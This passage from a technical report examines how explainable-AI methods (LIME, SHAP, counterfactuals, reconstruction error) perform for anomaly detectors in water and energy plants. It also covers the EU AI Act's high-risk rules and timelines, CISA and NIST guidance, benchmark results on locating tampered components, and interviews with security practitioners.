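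Other examples in the draft are difficult to reconcile. It treats surveillance of an electricity site's perimeter as high-risk, but not patrol robots that detect problems in a heating plant and cannot act on them, although many perimeter cameras cannot act on what they detect either. It also classes a pressure sensor in a water monitoring system as high-risk, but not a predictive maintenance tool for a gas pipeline if independent safety systems remain in place. The detector on the waterworks pump could be classed either way, depending on how its vendor describes it and what else protects the pump.

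The critical-entity condition depends on the buyer's status. A *critical entity* is an organisation that a member state has designated under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on protecting essential services. The same grid monitor is therefore high-risk at a utility with that designation but not at a utility without it. A utility need not tell vendors that it is designated. McCann FitzGerald report that it can instead require high-risk compliance in its procurement documents.

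An undesignated utility is free to write the same requirement into its contracts. But small operators, which are probably less likely to be designated, also have less bargaining power and fewer specialists to question a vendor. A town with two IT staff may need understandable alerts more than a national grid company does.

All of this could still change. The guidelines are not binding. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national supervisors will probably follow the Commission's reading. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. There was no sign of it by early December.

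### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those used in infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

According to the preamble of the amending law, the postponement covers the Act's rules on classification, its requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter, so the general date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply to it. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Probably no one could use the right before then.

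According to McCann FitzGerald, the Act will not apply to an infrastructure system that was in use before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly. A system used by a public authority must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design stays the same. A city that runs its own traffic control would probably have to meet that deadline, whereas a private grid company would not.

This exemption can also cover machines installed later. The European Parliament and Council explain that it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. If a vendor sold its first copy of a detector in 2026, a private utility could buy another copy in 2031 and none of the high-risk duties would apply, as long as the design had not changed significantly.

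The exemption also gives vendors an incentive to leave old designs unchanged, which is bad for anomaly detectors because they need updating as plants change. The effect will depend largely on whether retraining a detector on new data counts as a significant change to its design, which the preamble leaves open.

### Voluntary guidance for operators

The guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 is voluntary, but it covers AI in operational technology generally, whether or not a government has designated the operator. The German and Dutch cybersecurity agencies co-wrote it, so it is also relevant to utilities covered by the AI Act.

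The agencies list lack of explainability as a separate risk. They link it to longer recovery times, harder troubleshooting and threats to physical safety, because staff who can't follow a model's reasoning struggle to diagnose its errors. They advise operators to ask for clear documentation of how a system reached its outputs and, where possible, to explore interpretable models or tools that make decisions easier to understand.

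The agencies also write that it is "an open question" whether explanation techniques would be adequate for operational technology because, they say, the makers of these tools design them to help AI developers understand a model, not to help an operator who has two minutes to decide whether to stop a pump. The agencies ask operators only to explore the tools, so a utility could not cite this guidance as evidence that a feature attribution makes an alert safe to act on.

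Much of the other advice would help even if the model stayed opaque. The agencies suggest training staff to check an AI output against other sources, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. At the waterworks, an engineer could touch the pump and feel that it is running normally, which no analysis of the model could show. The agencies also want operators to know how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of real events, and to log inputs, outputs and times so that investigators can trace a decision later.

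In a hypothetical example about a generator, the agencies require that false alarms be rare and that alarms "provide context, remaining actionable". This is closer to what an operator needs than the AI Act's requirement that deployers be able to interpret an output, because it addresses what the operator can do with the alarm.

The agencies advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person in the loop, and write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also recommend contracts that require vendors to disclose the AI features in their products, report any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and let the operator switch features off. Contracts are the most practical way to make voluntary guidance enforceable, since a court can hold a vendor to its agreement to document how a detector reaches its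 decisions.

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In April 2026, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced that the agency would adapt its general AI risk management framework for use in critical infrastructure. The two-page concept note lists "deterministic behavior, explainability, graceful degradation, and fail-safe operation" among the sector's stringent requirements. It does not define explainability, set a test for it or identify who should receive an explanation. It invites operators and developers to contribute but gives no date for a draft.

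The note's eight examples of trustworthy systems suggest where NIST expects explanations to matter. A diagnostic assistant provides "traceable, auditable rationales", and a tool that monitors compliance and risk is explainable. For AI agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own, Sheh and Stanley mention tested and verified guardrails. For plant monitoring, they mention protection against manipulated inputs and checks that conditions are still within the range in which the system was verified. They do not mention explanation in either of these last two examples, which are the closest of the eight to a security decision.

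## Whether an explanation matches what the model did

Neither the AI Act nor the guidance from CISA and NIST sets a test for whether an explanation matches what the model did. A vendor could respond to a demand for explanations with a display that highlights part of a camera image, or lists three sensors beside each alarm, even if it had little to do with how the model reached its score.

Such a display would be unfaithful, but it could still be *plausible*, meaning that it seems reasonable to the reader. Suppose a camera system was trained on photographs in which most of the people holding guns stood in front of the same brick wall, and it now flags anyone near brick. An explanation that shaded the person's hand would look sensible but hide the fault. To be faithful, it would have to shade the bricks, even though that would look absurd.

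Even a faithful explanation can mislead someone about what caused a problem. If an intruder tampers with a tank level and the flow changes in response, a detector may raise an alarm because of the flow reading. A faithful explanation will then list the flow reading first, even though the intruder tampered with the tank level.

### Four ways to explain an alarm

A hypothetical waterworks detector has two inputs, the tank level L and the state P of the pump that fills the tank. A full tank or a running pump is normal on its own, but a pump that keeps running when the tank is full may cause a flood. The tank is now full, the pump is running, and the detector's score is 0.9.

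Most explanation methods estimate what the score would have been without some of those facts. A model usually can't run with an input missing, so the software substitutes *baseline* values, here a half-full tank and a stopped pump.

| Inputs known | What the detector receives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Half-full tank, pump off | 0.1 |
| L only | Full tank, pump off | 0.3 |
| P only | Half-full tank, pump on | 0.2 |
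| Both | Full tank, pump on | 0.9 |

*LIME*, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, imitates the model near one input with a much simpler model.

1. It makes many copies of the input with random changes.
2. It runs the model on each copy and records the score.
3. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original.
4. It fits a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, to those scores. The coefficients are the explanation.

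LIME picks the simple model g that minimises loss(f, g, π) + Ω(g). The loss measures how badly g matches the real model f, π gives more weight to altered copies of the input that are close to the original, and Ω penalises complicated explanations.

If LIME used only the four rows of the table and weighted them equally, the coefficients would be 0.45 for L and 0.35 for P. The fitted model would then score the actual alarm at 0.775 instead of 0.9, because a weighted sum can't represent two facts that are dangerous only together. If LIME ignored the row least like the alarm, the coefficients would rise to 0.7 for L and 0.6 for P. The explanation therefore depends on how wide a neighbourhood someone chose.

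*SHAP*, short for Shapley additive explanations, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages over every possible order. The attribution for input i is:

aᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs without i, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have their real values. The second bracket is the *marginal contribution* of i, the change in the score when i is added to S. The first bracket is the fraction of all input orderings in which the inputs before i are exactly those in S. With two inputs there are two orderings, so each counts for half.

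- L: ½ × (0.3 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.45
- P: ½ × (0.2 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.35

The attributions sum to 0.8, which is the score of 0.9 minus the baseline of 0.1. The full tank alone adds 0.2 and the running pump alone adds 0.1. The other 0.5 comes from the combination, and SHAP splits it equally between the two, giving 0.45 and 0.35. An operator who sees only those two numbers can't tell that neither fact would have been worrying alone.

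The same detector and the same alarm give very different attributions with a different baseline.

| Baseline | Attribution for L | Attribution for P | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-full tank, pump off | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Full tank, pump off | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Half-full tank, pump on | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

All three rows are arithmetically correct, but they measure different things. The second compares the alarm with a full tank at rest, so the level accounts for none of the difference. In practice, SHAP often averages over many baseline examples from the training data, so an engineer can change the explanation by picking a different reference month, without changing the detector. With 50 inputs, there are also more than a quadrillion sets of inputs to average over, so the software has to estimate from a sample.

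*Reconstruction error* can explain an alarm without a separate explanation method. Many industrial detectors predict each sensor's reading from the recent past, square the difference between the prediction and the actual reading, and raise an alarm if the average over all sensors is too high. To explain the alarm, the software ranks the sensors by their individual squared errors.

That ranking faithfully shows how the total arose, because the detector added up those same errors. It doesn't explain why the model predicted what it did, and the largest error may not belong to the tampered sensor. Suppose an intruder falsifies the tank level slightly, the controller reacts, and the readings for level, flow and pressure end up 0.5, 2 and 1.5 units away from their predictions. The squared errors are 0.25, 4 and 2.25, so flow accounts for about 62 percent of the total and the falsified level for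 about 4 percent.

A *counterfactual* changes an input and runs the model again. If the alarm threshold is 0.5, stopping the pump would have cleared the alarm by lowering the score to 0.3, and a half-full tank would have cleared it by lowering the score to 0.2. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) turns counterfactuals into attributions in two ways. The first replaces one real value with its normal average and measures how far the detector's error falls. The second starts with normal averages, puts in one real value, and measures how far the error rises. Applied to the tank's scores, the first method gives 0.7 for the tank level and 0.6 for the pump, and the second gives 0.2 and 0.1. With only two inputs, SHAP's value for each is the average of its two results, which is 0.45 for the tank level and 0.35 for the pump.

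A counterfactual is completely faithful to the model for the one change it tests, because it reports the model's own output. But that change may produce a state the plant can never be in, such as a running pump with no flow and normal pressure. The model's training data contains no examples of such a state, so its score for that state may mean little.

### Testing for faithfulness

Researchers have no known correct explanation of an opaque model's output to check against, so they test faithfulness indirectly. The most common test removes inputs by replacing them with a baseline value. If an explanation is faithful, replacing an input with a high attribution score should change the output a lot. One version, the *faithfulness correlation*, replaces random groups of inputs and measures how closely the drop in output tracks the sum of each group's attribution scores, with 1 being a perfect match.

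Deletion tests have the same problem with impossible states as counterfactuals, and their results also depend on the baseline the test uses. In the tank example, an explanation that uses the full-tank baseline gives the level a score of zero. If a test "deletes" the level by setting it to half full, the output falls by 0.7 and the test marks the explanation as unfaithful, even though it is correct for the full-tank baseline.

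Another version retrains the model without the supposedly important inputs. Krishna, Han and colleagues object in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that people who need explanations often have no access to the underlying model. Retraining also produces a new model, which may perform well without inputs that the old one relied on.

*Stability* tests check that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations. An analyst would rightly be suspicious if two alerts a second apart had unrelated explanations. But a program that attributed every alarm to the flow meter would pass these tests regardless of how the model worked. Accurate explanations could also fail them if the model switches abruptly between two rules, because the explanations should then switch too.

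In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (2025), Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues applied several such tests to real alerts from the SOC of Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia. They trained a neural network to sort groups of alerts into important and irrelevant, using 10,000 of each. It classified 3,985 of 4,000 test cases correctly. They then explained 2,000 of its decisions with LIME, SHAP and two methods that use the network's internal values, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each input along a path from a baseline to the real values. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input.

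| Method | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Monotonicity (higher is better) | Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | Overlap with analysts' choices (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 78% | 0.001 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 60% | 0.362 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 64% | 0.025 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 74% | 0.177 | 0.34 |

DeepLIFT came first on all four measures, but the order of the other methods depends on the measure. Faithfulness correlation and monotonicity are both supposed to measure faithfulness. Monotonicity checks whether the model's probability responds to inputs as their importance would suggest. LIME easily beats integrated gradients on one of these two measures and loses to it on the other, so a buyer who asked a vendor for "a faithfulness score" could see either method ranked higher.

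The last column measures plausibility. The SOC's analysts named five inputs they consider important, and the researchers checked how many of them each explanation ranked highly. Kalakoti and colleagues call this reliability and treat the overlap as validation. But a model can reach correct answers from inputs no analyst would choose, and a faithful explanation of that model should score badly here. A related measure in the study, the share of total attribution that falls on the analysts' five inputs, averages 0.78 for DeepLIFT, with a standard deviation of 25. The measure divides by a total in which positive and negative attributions can cancel, so its average is close to meaningless.

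Since the network made only 15 mistakes in the test set, nearly all the explanations explained correct decisions. The study therefore can't show whether explanations stay faithful when the model is wrong, which is when an analyst most needs them.

### When explanations disagree

A team that can't test faithfulness directly may run several explanation methods and see whether they agree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

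Krishna and colleagues then measured how much six methods disagreed on four datasets. Their simplest measure is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five with three shared entries score 0.6. Stricter measures also require the shared inputs to have the same rank, or to push the output in the same direction. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10 percent of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when scoring whole regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, another gradient method, had a correlation of only 0.001 when scoring single pixels.

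None of the datasets came from security, but disagreement tended to increase with the number of inputs, and possibly with model complexity. That is discouraging for network detectors, which often have dozens of inputs or more (Kitsune has 115).

In a follow-up study, participants looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. When SHAP was one of the options, they chose it two-thirds of the time. A security team that picked a favourite method in this way would see consistent explanations only because it had stopped looking at the others.

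Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being unfaithful. The three SHAP results for the tank disagree completely about which input matters, yet none contains an error. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because methods can share a flaw. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, and lets developers control how much disagreement remains. The resulting model might really be easier to explain, but a vendor could also advertise the improved agreement without checking that the explanations match the model. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately fool both LIME and SHAP.

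### What an attribution can't tell an operator

People naturally take a large positive attribution for the flow reading to mean that a higher reading would have raised the alarm score further, and an attribution of zero to mean that changing the reading would have made no difference. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of attribution methods can't support such conclusions in general.

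The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A *complete* method produces attributions that sum to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. If a model adds up one effect per input, a *linear* method gives each input an attribution that depends only on that input's own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and their supporters often cite these properties as a reason to trust them.

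Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a detector's score rises or falls as the tank level increases slightly, and has only the attribution to go on. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any rule the engineer could use to guess:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is how often the rule gives "rises" when that is the right answer, and specificity is how often it gives "falls" when that is the right answer. Both are measured in the worst case over all the models the engineer can't rule out. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit, so the engineer can't be sure of doing better with SHAP.

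The proof works because a complete attribution has to account for everything between the baseline and the real input. A flexible model can behave in any way near the real input and compensate elsewhere, so two models whose outputs move in opposite directions near that input can have the same attribution. The tank is a simple case of the same mistake, since the level has an attribution of zero with the full-tank baseline, yet lowering it to half full cuts the score from 0.9 to 0.2.

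The theorem allows for the worst possible model, and attributions might be more reliable on models trained in practice. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether attributions could show which way to change an input to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to an input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

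These results show that SHAP's division of a score doesn't answer the questions operators are likely to ask, though they don't refute SHAP as a way of dividing it up. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In their example, checking whether a model responds to small changes in ten inputs takes about 20,000 runs, and it detects a real response more than 90 percent of the time with no false positives, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly. Many operational questions take far fewer runs. For example, it takes one run to find out whether the alarm would have gone off with the pump stopped.

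### Finding the part someone tampered with

Operators of industrial plants mostly want to know where to look. Researchers can test whether an explanation helps with that by tampering with a sensor and checking whether the explanation ranks it near the top. This measures usefulness more than faithfulness, because even a perfectly faithful explanation will pick the wrong sensor if the detector reacted to the wrong one.

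Paul, Vijayshankar and Macwan (2024), in *Demystifying Cyberattacks*, could have run such a test but did not. Working at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), they falsified data from a simulated solar installation by multiplying randomly chosen values by five or deleting them. They trained a model with six inputs to recognise the falsified data, and it misclassified two of 1,452 test cases. They note that such high performance could be a sign of overfitting or of test data leaking into training. The test set was also unusual for security work, since 94 percent of the cases were attacks.

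They then used LIME to explain two cases. In one, an inverter's power forecast pushed the model strongly towards "attack", while three other inputs pushed it towards "normal". They infer from this that the attack had not changed those three inputs. LIME can't establish that, because a falsified value may still push the model towards "normal". Their procedure recorded which values it had changed, so they could have checked the inference, but they report no such comparison and no faithfulness test. The study shows little more than that LIME can produce a readable chart for solar data.

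Fung, Zeng and Bauer ran the test on a much larger scale, with 156 manipulations of single sensors or *actuators* (pumps, valves and other devices that carry out a controller's commands). Recorded attacks on two real water testbeds in Singapore, the SWaT treatment plant and the WADI distribution network, supplied 67 of them. The other 89 came from a simulated chemical process. Earlier work had tested only ten of the 32 attacks in the SWaT data, and reported that reconstruction errors correctly located eight of those ten.

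For each of five detectors, the researchers ranked the components by error at the moment the alarm went off.

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Correct component ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (CNN) | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% |
| Gated recurrent network (GRU) | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% |
| Long short-term memory network (LSTM) | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% |
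| PASAD, a statistical method | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% |
| Autoregression, a statistical method | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% |

The detectors that caught the most manipulations were not the best at locating them. The two statistical methods model each sensor separately, so they are especially likely to flag components that are only reacting to the attack.

More sophisticated explanations did no better than raw errors at that moment. Fung and colleagues compare methods by average rank, which is the tampered component's position in the list divided by the number of components. A score of 0.1 means the top tenth of the list, and a random order gives about 0.5. On the three neural detectors, raw errors scored between 0.14 and 0.19, while SHAP, saliency maps (a gradient method) and LEMNA (a relative of LIME designed for security) scored between 0.19 and 0.26.

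Yet the same three methods had outperformed raw errors in a simpler test, which showed that they can trace a single disturbance through the model. The researchers started from an input that the model predicted perfectly, changed one component and compared where each method ranked it. For the convolutional network on SWaT, the changed component's average position was 2.6 with the saliency map and SHAP, 3.8 with LEMNA and 16.4 with raw error.

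Real attacks are harder to explain mainly because of timing. In one attack on SWaT, a falsified chemical reading shut down a filtering stage, and a detector took more than 100 seconds to raise an alarm. By then, many other readings had drifted too. If the alarm goes off immediately, most of the model's input still comes from before the attack. When the researchers used data starting exactly when the attack did, LEMNA's average rank improved from about 0.24 to 0.10. Control room operators don't know the starting time during an attack. Investigators can search for it afterwards if the plant has kept its data, and LEMNA worked about as well on manipulations the detectors had missed.

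The type of component also mattered. Even with ideal timing, every method did poorly on actuators that are simply on or off, with average ranks between 0.25 and 0.36 for the neural detectors, probably because the methods treat "on" and "off" as points on a continuous scale. An intruder who closes a valve at a waterworks would exploit this weakness. Results were even worse for gradual manipulation. In five simulated cases, changing a sensor's reading slowly instead of all at once moved LEMNA's average rank on the convolutional network from 0.12 to 0.55, which is no better than chance.

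Combining raw errors, saliency maps and LEMNA worked better than using any of them alone. The recommendation to combine them is sensible, but the operator still gets a list of places to check rather than a diagnosis.

### Later tests on the same plants

Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025) came closest to a replication in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*. They used the same ranking measure and similar neural detectors, and averaged the explanations over the 50 time steps after each alarm. SHAP ranked a tampered component first 6 percent of the time on SWaT and 71 percent on WADI. LIME never ranked one first on either.

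The WADI figure's restriction to single-component attacks doesn't explain the gap, because SHAP did slightly better on SWaT's multi-component attacks than on SWaT's attacks overall. A vendor could truthfully quote either number for the same method, so a utility would need to test the method on its own plant.

Avdalović and colleagues also propose a method that scores pairs of components as well as single ones. This would address the tank problem, where most of the score came from a combination. On SWaT attacks involving several components, the method ranked a tampered component first 25 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for SHAP. The comparison is based on eight detected attacks, and SHAP had the better average rank over all SWaT attacks.

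Other researchers have tried to model causes directly. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) reports a mean reciprocal rank of 0.84 for finding the main cause of an anomaly. A method that always ranked the true cause first would score 1, and one that always ranked it second would score 0.5. This would be a large improvement if it holds up in other researchers' tests. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports less encouraging results for a different new method on SWaT. The method's top three suggestions included every tampered component in seven of the 24 attacks listed, some but not all of them in another seven, and none in the remaining ten.

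### Catching a model that learned the wrong thing

Explanations have a better record when engineers use them to inspect a model before deployment. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) built Trustee, which uses a trained model and its training data to produce a decision tree that imitates the model, along with a report on possible problems. When they applied it to published network-security models, they found that some had learned *shortcuts*, which are features of the training data that give the right answer for the wrong reason. Others relied on coincidental correlations or were likely to fail on traffic unlike their training data.

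Suppose a lab recorded all of its attack traffic from one machine, and that machine's packets happened to carry an unusual value in a routine counter. A model could score almost perfectly by checking the counter. Ordinary tests on data from the same lab would miss this. But a decision tree that imitates the model would probably have the counter at its first branch, and an engineer who knows networks would see at once that the counter has nothing to do with attacks.

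The tree is still an approximation, and its overall agreement with the model can be misleading. The detector in the earlier example raised about 1,010 alerts for every million events. A tree that never raised an alert would agree with the detector on 99.9 percent of events. Engineers should therefore check agreement on the alerts separately.

Engineers can also test on the original model whether a shortcut suggested by the tree is real. An engineer who suspects that the model relies on the counter can change it in some harmless packets and run the model on them. If the model now raises alarms, it has the fault, even if the tree only roughly approximates it. If it doesn't, the engineer has lost a few minutes. A control-room operator who gets a wrong explanation during an attack may have no time for such a check.

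## Whether an operator can act on an explanation

An operator can receive a perfectly faithful explanation of an alarm and still not know what to do about it. Whether an explanation can be acted on depends on who receives it. A list of influential inputs is very useful to the engineer who trained the detector, but an operator alone on a night shift may be unable to do anything with it.

Plant engineers already have a standard for ordinary alarms, which go off when one reading crosses a fixed limit. According to Processing Magazine's *From alarm floods to actionable alerts*, every alarm should require a defined response and show the operator what is abnormal, what to do, how quickly to do it and what will happen otherwise. Engineers can write this guidance in advance for a high-water alarm because it has only a few likely causes. They can't do the same for an anomaly detector, which may raise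 an alarm for almost any unusual combination of readings. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) notes that plants typically don't automate recovery from safety alarms because the possible causes vary so widely. The operator has to work out the cause, sometimes after watching automated equipment for a long time.

### A tank that fills when it should be draining

Suppose river water flows through an inlet valve into a tank at a treatment plant, and a pump sends it on to the filters. The open valve lets in 60 cubic metres an hour, and the pump removes 40. The tank has a floor area of 20 square metres and overflows at a depth of 4 metres. When the water is 3.2 metres deep, the controller closes the valve so the pump can lower the level.

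One night an intruder forces the valve open and makes it report "closed". The level should be falling by 2 metres an hour (40 ÷ 20), but it is rising by 1 metre an hour (20 ÷ 20). An anomaly detector raises an alarm when the water is 3.5 metres deep, half an hour before the tank will overflow.

The detector predicts each reading from the others and from the recent past. The valve's false reading and the pump's flow match their predictions, but the level is far off. A *ranked feature list* therefore puts the level sensor first, the pump flow a distant second and the valve last. The list is faithful, because the detector did react to the level. But the level sensor is correctly measuring the effect of a problem elsewhere. An operator who assumes the top entry is the cause will send a technician to recalibrate a working sensor. An operator who stops the pump as a precaution will do more harm,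 because all 60 cubic metres an hour will then stay in the tank, which will overflow in 10 minutes instead of 30.

A *counterfactual* may be more useful, depending on which one the software picks. One is that the alarm would not have gone off if the water had been 2.6 metres deep, the depth it would have reached by now with the valve closed. This is true but doesn't tell the operator how to get the water to that depth. Another is that the alarm would not have gone off if the valve had reported "open", because the tank normally fills when its valve is open. This is a clue, since it shows that the valve's reported position is inconsistent with the water level. But an operator in a hurry could read it as advice to open the valve, and software that looks for the smallest change to the readings might never offer it.

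Compare a fuller account of the same alarm:

> The inlet valve is probably open, although its status reads "closed". The level is rising by 1 metre an hour while the pump removes 40 cubic metres an hour, so about 60 must be coming in, which is the flow through the open valve. Check the position indicator on the valve itself. If it is open, close the hand valve upstream and keep the pump running. The tank will overflow in about 30 minutes.

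An operator could act on this at once. Writing it takes knowledge that the detector doesn't have.

| What the operator receives | Knowledge needed besides the model |
|---|---|
| Ranked feature list | An asset list that translates a tag such as "LT-301" into "level sensor, raw water tank" |
| Counterfactual | Which settings staff can change, and which combinations of readings are physically possible |
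| Suspected cause | A piping diagram that shows what feeds the tank |
| Supporting evidence | The tank's floor area and the flow rates of the valve and pump |
| Independent check | Which instruments work without the controller, and where they are |
| Response and deadline | The tank's height, the operating procedure, and who may close the hand valve |

A detector may learn some of the physics from its training data, but it can't learn from sensor readings where a hand valve is or who has permission to close it. Many organisations would struggle to supply that information. In its 2025 survey of industrial security, the training company SANS found that only about one in eight organisations could see every stage of an attack on their control systems. Monitoring was strongest for site-wide systems and dropped sharply for controllers and field devices, where the valve and the level sensor are.

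The suspected cause could also be wrong. A failing level sensor might show a rising level while the tank was draining. The arithmetic makes this less likely, because a failing sensor would have to drift at exactly the rate that matches an open valve, but the operator would need to look at the valve to rule it out. An uncertain explanation can still be useful if it comes with a quick, safe check, because a wrong explanation then wastes only a little of the operator's time.

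The check has to be independent of the equipment the intruder controls. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran has attacked controllers in water systems, energy and government facilities. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), the attackers altered the data on operators' screens. At such a plant, a second reading on the same screen would not be an independent check.

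The fuller account combines an explanation of the detector's output ("the level was far from its predicted value") with a diagnosis of the plant ("the valve is probably open"). Either can be true when the other is false, so a display should label them separately. Otherwise a vendor could present a guess about the valve as the reason for the model's output, which would mislead an engineer who later tried to fix the model.

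### The semantic gap

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few networks used machine learning to detect intrusions after years of promising research. One reason they gave was the *semantic gap* between finding an anomaly and knowing what it means for the network's operators. Researchers tended to stop once a detector could find departures from normal behaviour, but operators still had to decide whether a departure was an attack, which depended partly on local policy. File-sharing traffic, for example, may be routine at a university but alarming at a power station.

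Feature attribution can show which readings made the tank's behaviour unusual, but the operator also needs to know whether someone has forced a valve.

Even an explanation that named the valve might leave out the most important fact, whether the valve is broken or under attack. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, a 2020 study that includes interviews with plant operators and security researchers, reports that most machine-learning detectors can't distinguish a fault from an attack. The interviews confirmed that people and control systems respond very differently to the two. A plant that treats every anomaly as an attack may shut down a whole unit because of a worn sensor.

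Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to keep a detector's task narrow, which is still good advice. An engineer could write a rule that calculates the tank's inflow from its level and the pump flow, and raises an alarm if water is coming in while the valve reads "closed". The operator would understand that alarm without a separate explanation. But someone who understands the process has to write a rule for every tank and revise it whenever the equipment changes, and the rules catch only the contradictions that someone thought of. A plant could use them for its most dangerous equipment and use an anomaly detector for everything else.

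In *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kumar and Thing (2026) keep the neural network and present its decisions in a way that fits analysts' knowledge of the field. That should make explanations easier to read, but analysts who know the field may not know the particular plant.

### What practitioners ask for

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 security practitioners, including front-line analysts, team leads and managers, for about an hour each. The interviewers described four kinds of explanation and asked whether each would help.

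| Kind of explanation | Example | Thought it would help (of 18) | Had come across it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar examples | This file resembles three known pieces of malware | 16 | 3 |
| Object history | Earlier attacks involved this file | 16 | 4 |
| Highlighted features | This file contacts a server that attackers use | 15 | 3 |
| Confidence score | The file is malicious with 90 percent confidence | 14 | 7 |

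These numbers overstate the demand, because most participants were judging something they had never used, and it is easy to tell an interviewer that more information would help. Two participants thought none of the four would meet their needs. The sample is also too small to rank the options, and Mink and colleagues don't try to generalise from it. They recruited nobody from the European Economic Area, so the study provides little evidence about utilities that the EU's AI Act covers.

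Ten participants wanted explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted them to understand the security event itself. Most research on explanation methods serves the first purpose. Participants thought confidence scores could help them decide which alerts to examine by hand, but nobody mentioned using them to understand an attack.

Several of their requests amount to closing the semantic gap. One participant wanted to know who was attacking, why, whether there was a pattern, and which addresses and ports to block to stop an intruder from moving between machines. Others suggested that similar examples should come from the analyst's own network, and from roughly the last three or four months, because attackers change their methods. At the water plant, last month's stuck valve in the same tank would be a better comparison than attacks on other companies.

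One participant also suggested showing how colleagues had handled similar alerts. If 50 experienced analysts had given an alert low priority, this participant would rather spend time on another. This is an efficient way to share local knowledge, but it also spreads mistakes. If an intruder's activity looked like an alert that everyone ignored, analysts would overlook it for as long as they kept ignoring that kind of alert.

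Practitioners were wary of explanations that recommend actions. The participant who asked which ports to block also said that a general explanation was acceptable but that giving actionable information "tends to be risky". In the water tank case, for example, a wrong instruction to stop the pump could flood the building, whereas a wrong entry in a ranked list might waste a technician's time. Another participant worried that an incorrect explanation would lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack.

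*Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2025) reports interviews with 18 practitioners who protect industrial plants. They often struggled with tasks that come after detection, such as diagnosing an alarm, and the paper proposes building AI tools for those tasks. An earlier poster from the same project, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024), divides the work into setting up a detection system, diagnosing and responding to alarms, and improving the alarms afterwards. Most detectors help only with the first. A separate survey of more than 330 industrial security professionals suggests a similar difficulty. Its author told SANS that organisations were catching problems fast, and that the challenge was "what happens after the alarm sounds".

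### Doubts about whether explanations come first

Neither group of practitioners ranked explanations first. Most of Mink and colleagues' interviewees cared more about whether a tool classified events correctly, and they saw false positives as a tool's worst problem in practice. They wanted machine learning to run alongside rules, not replace them.

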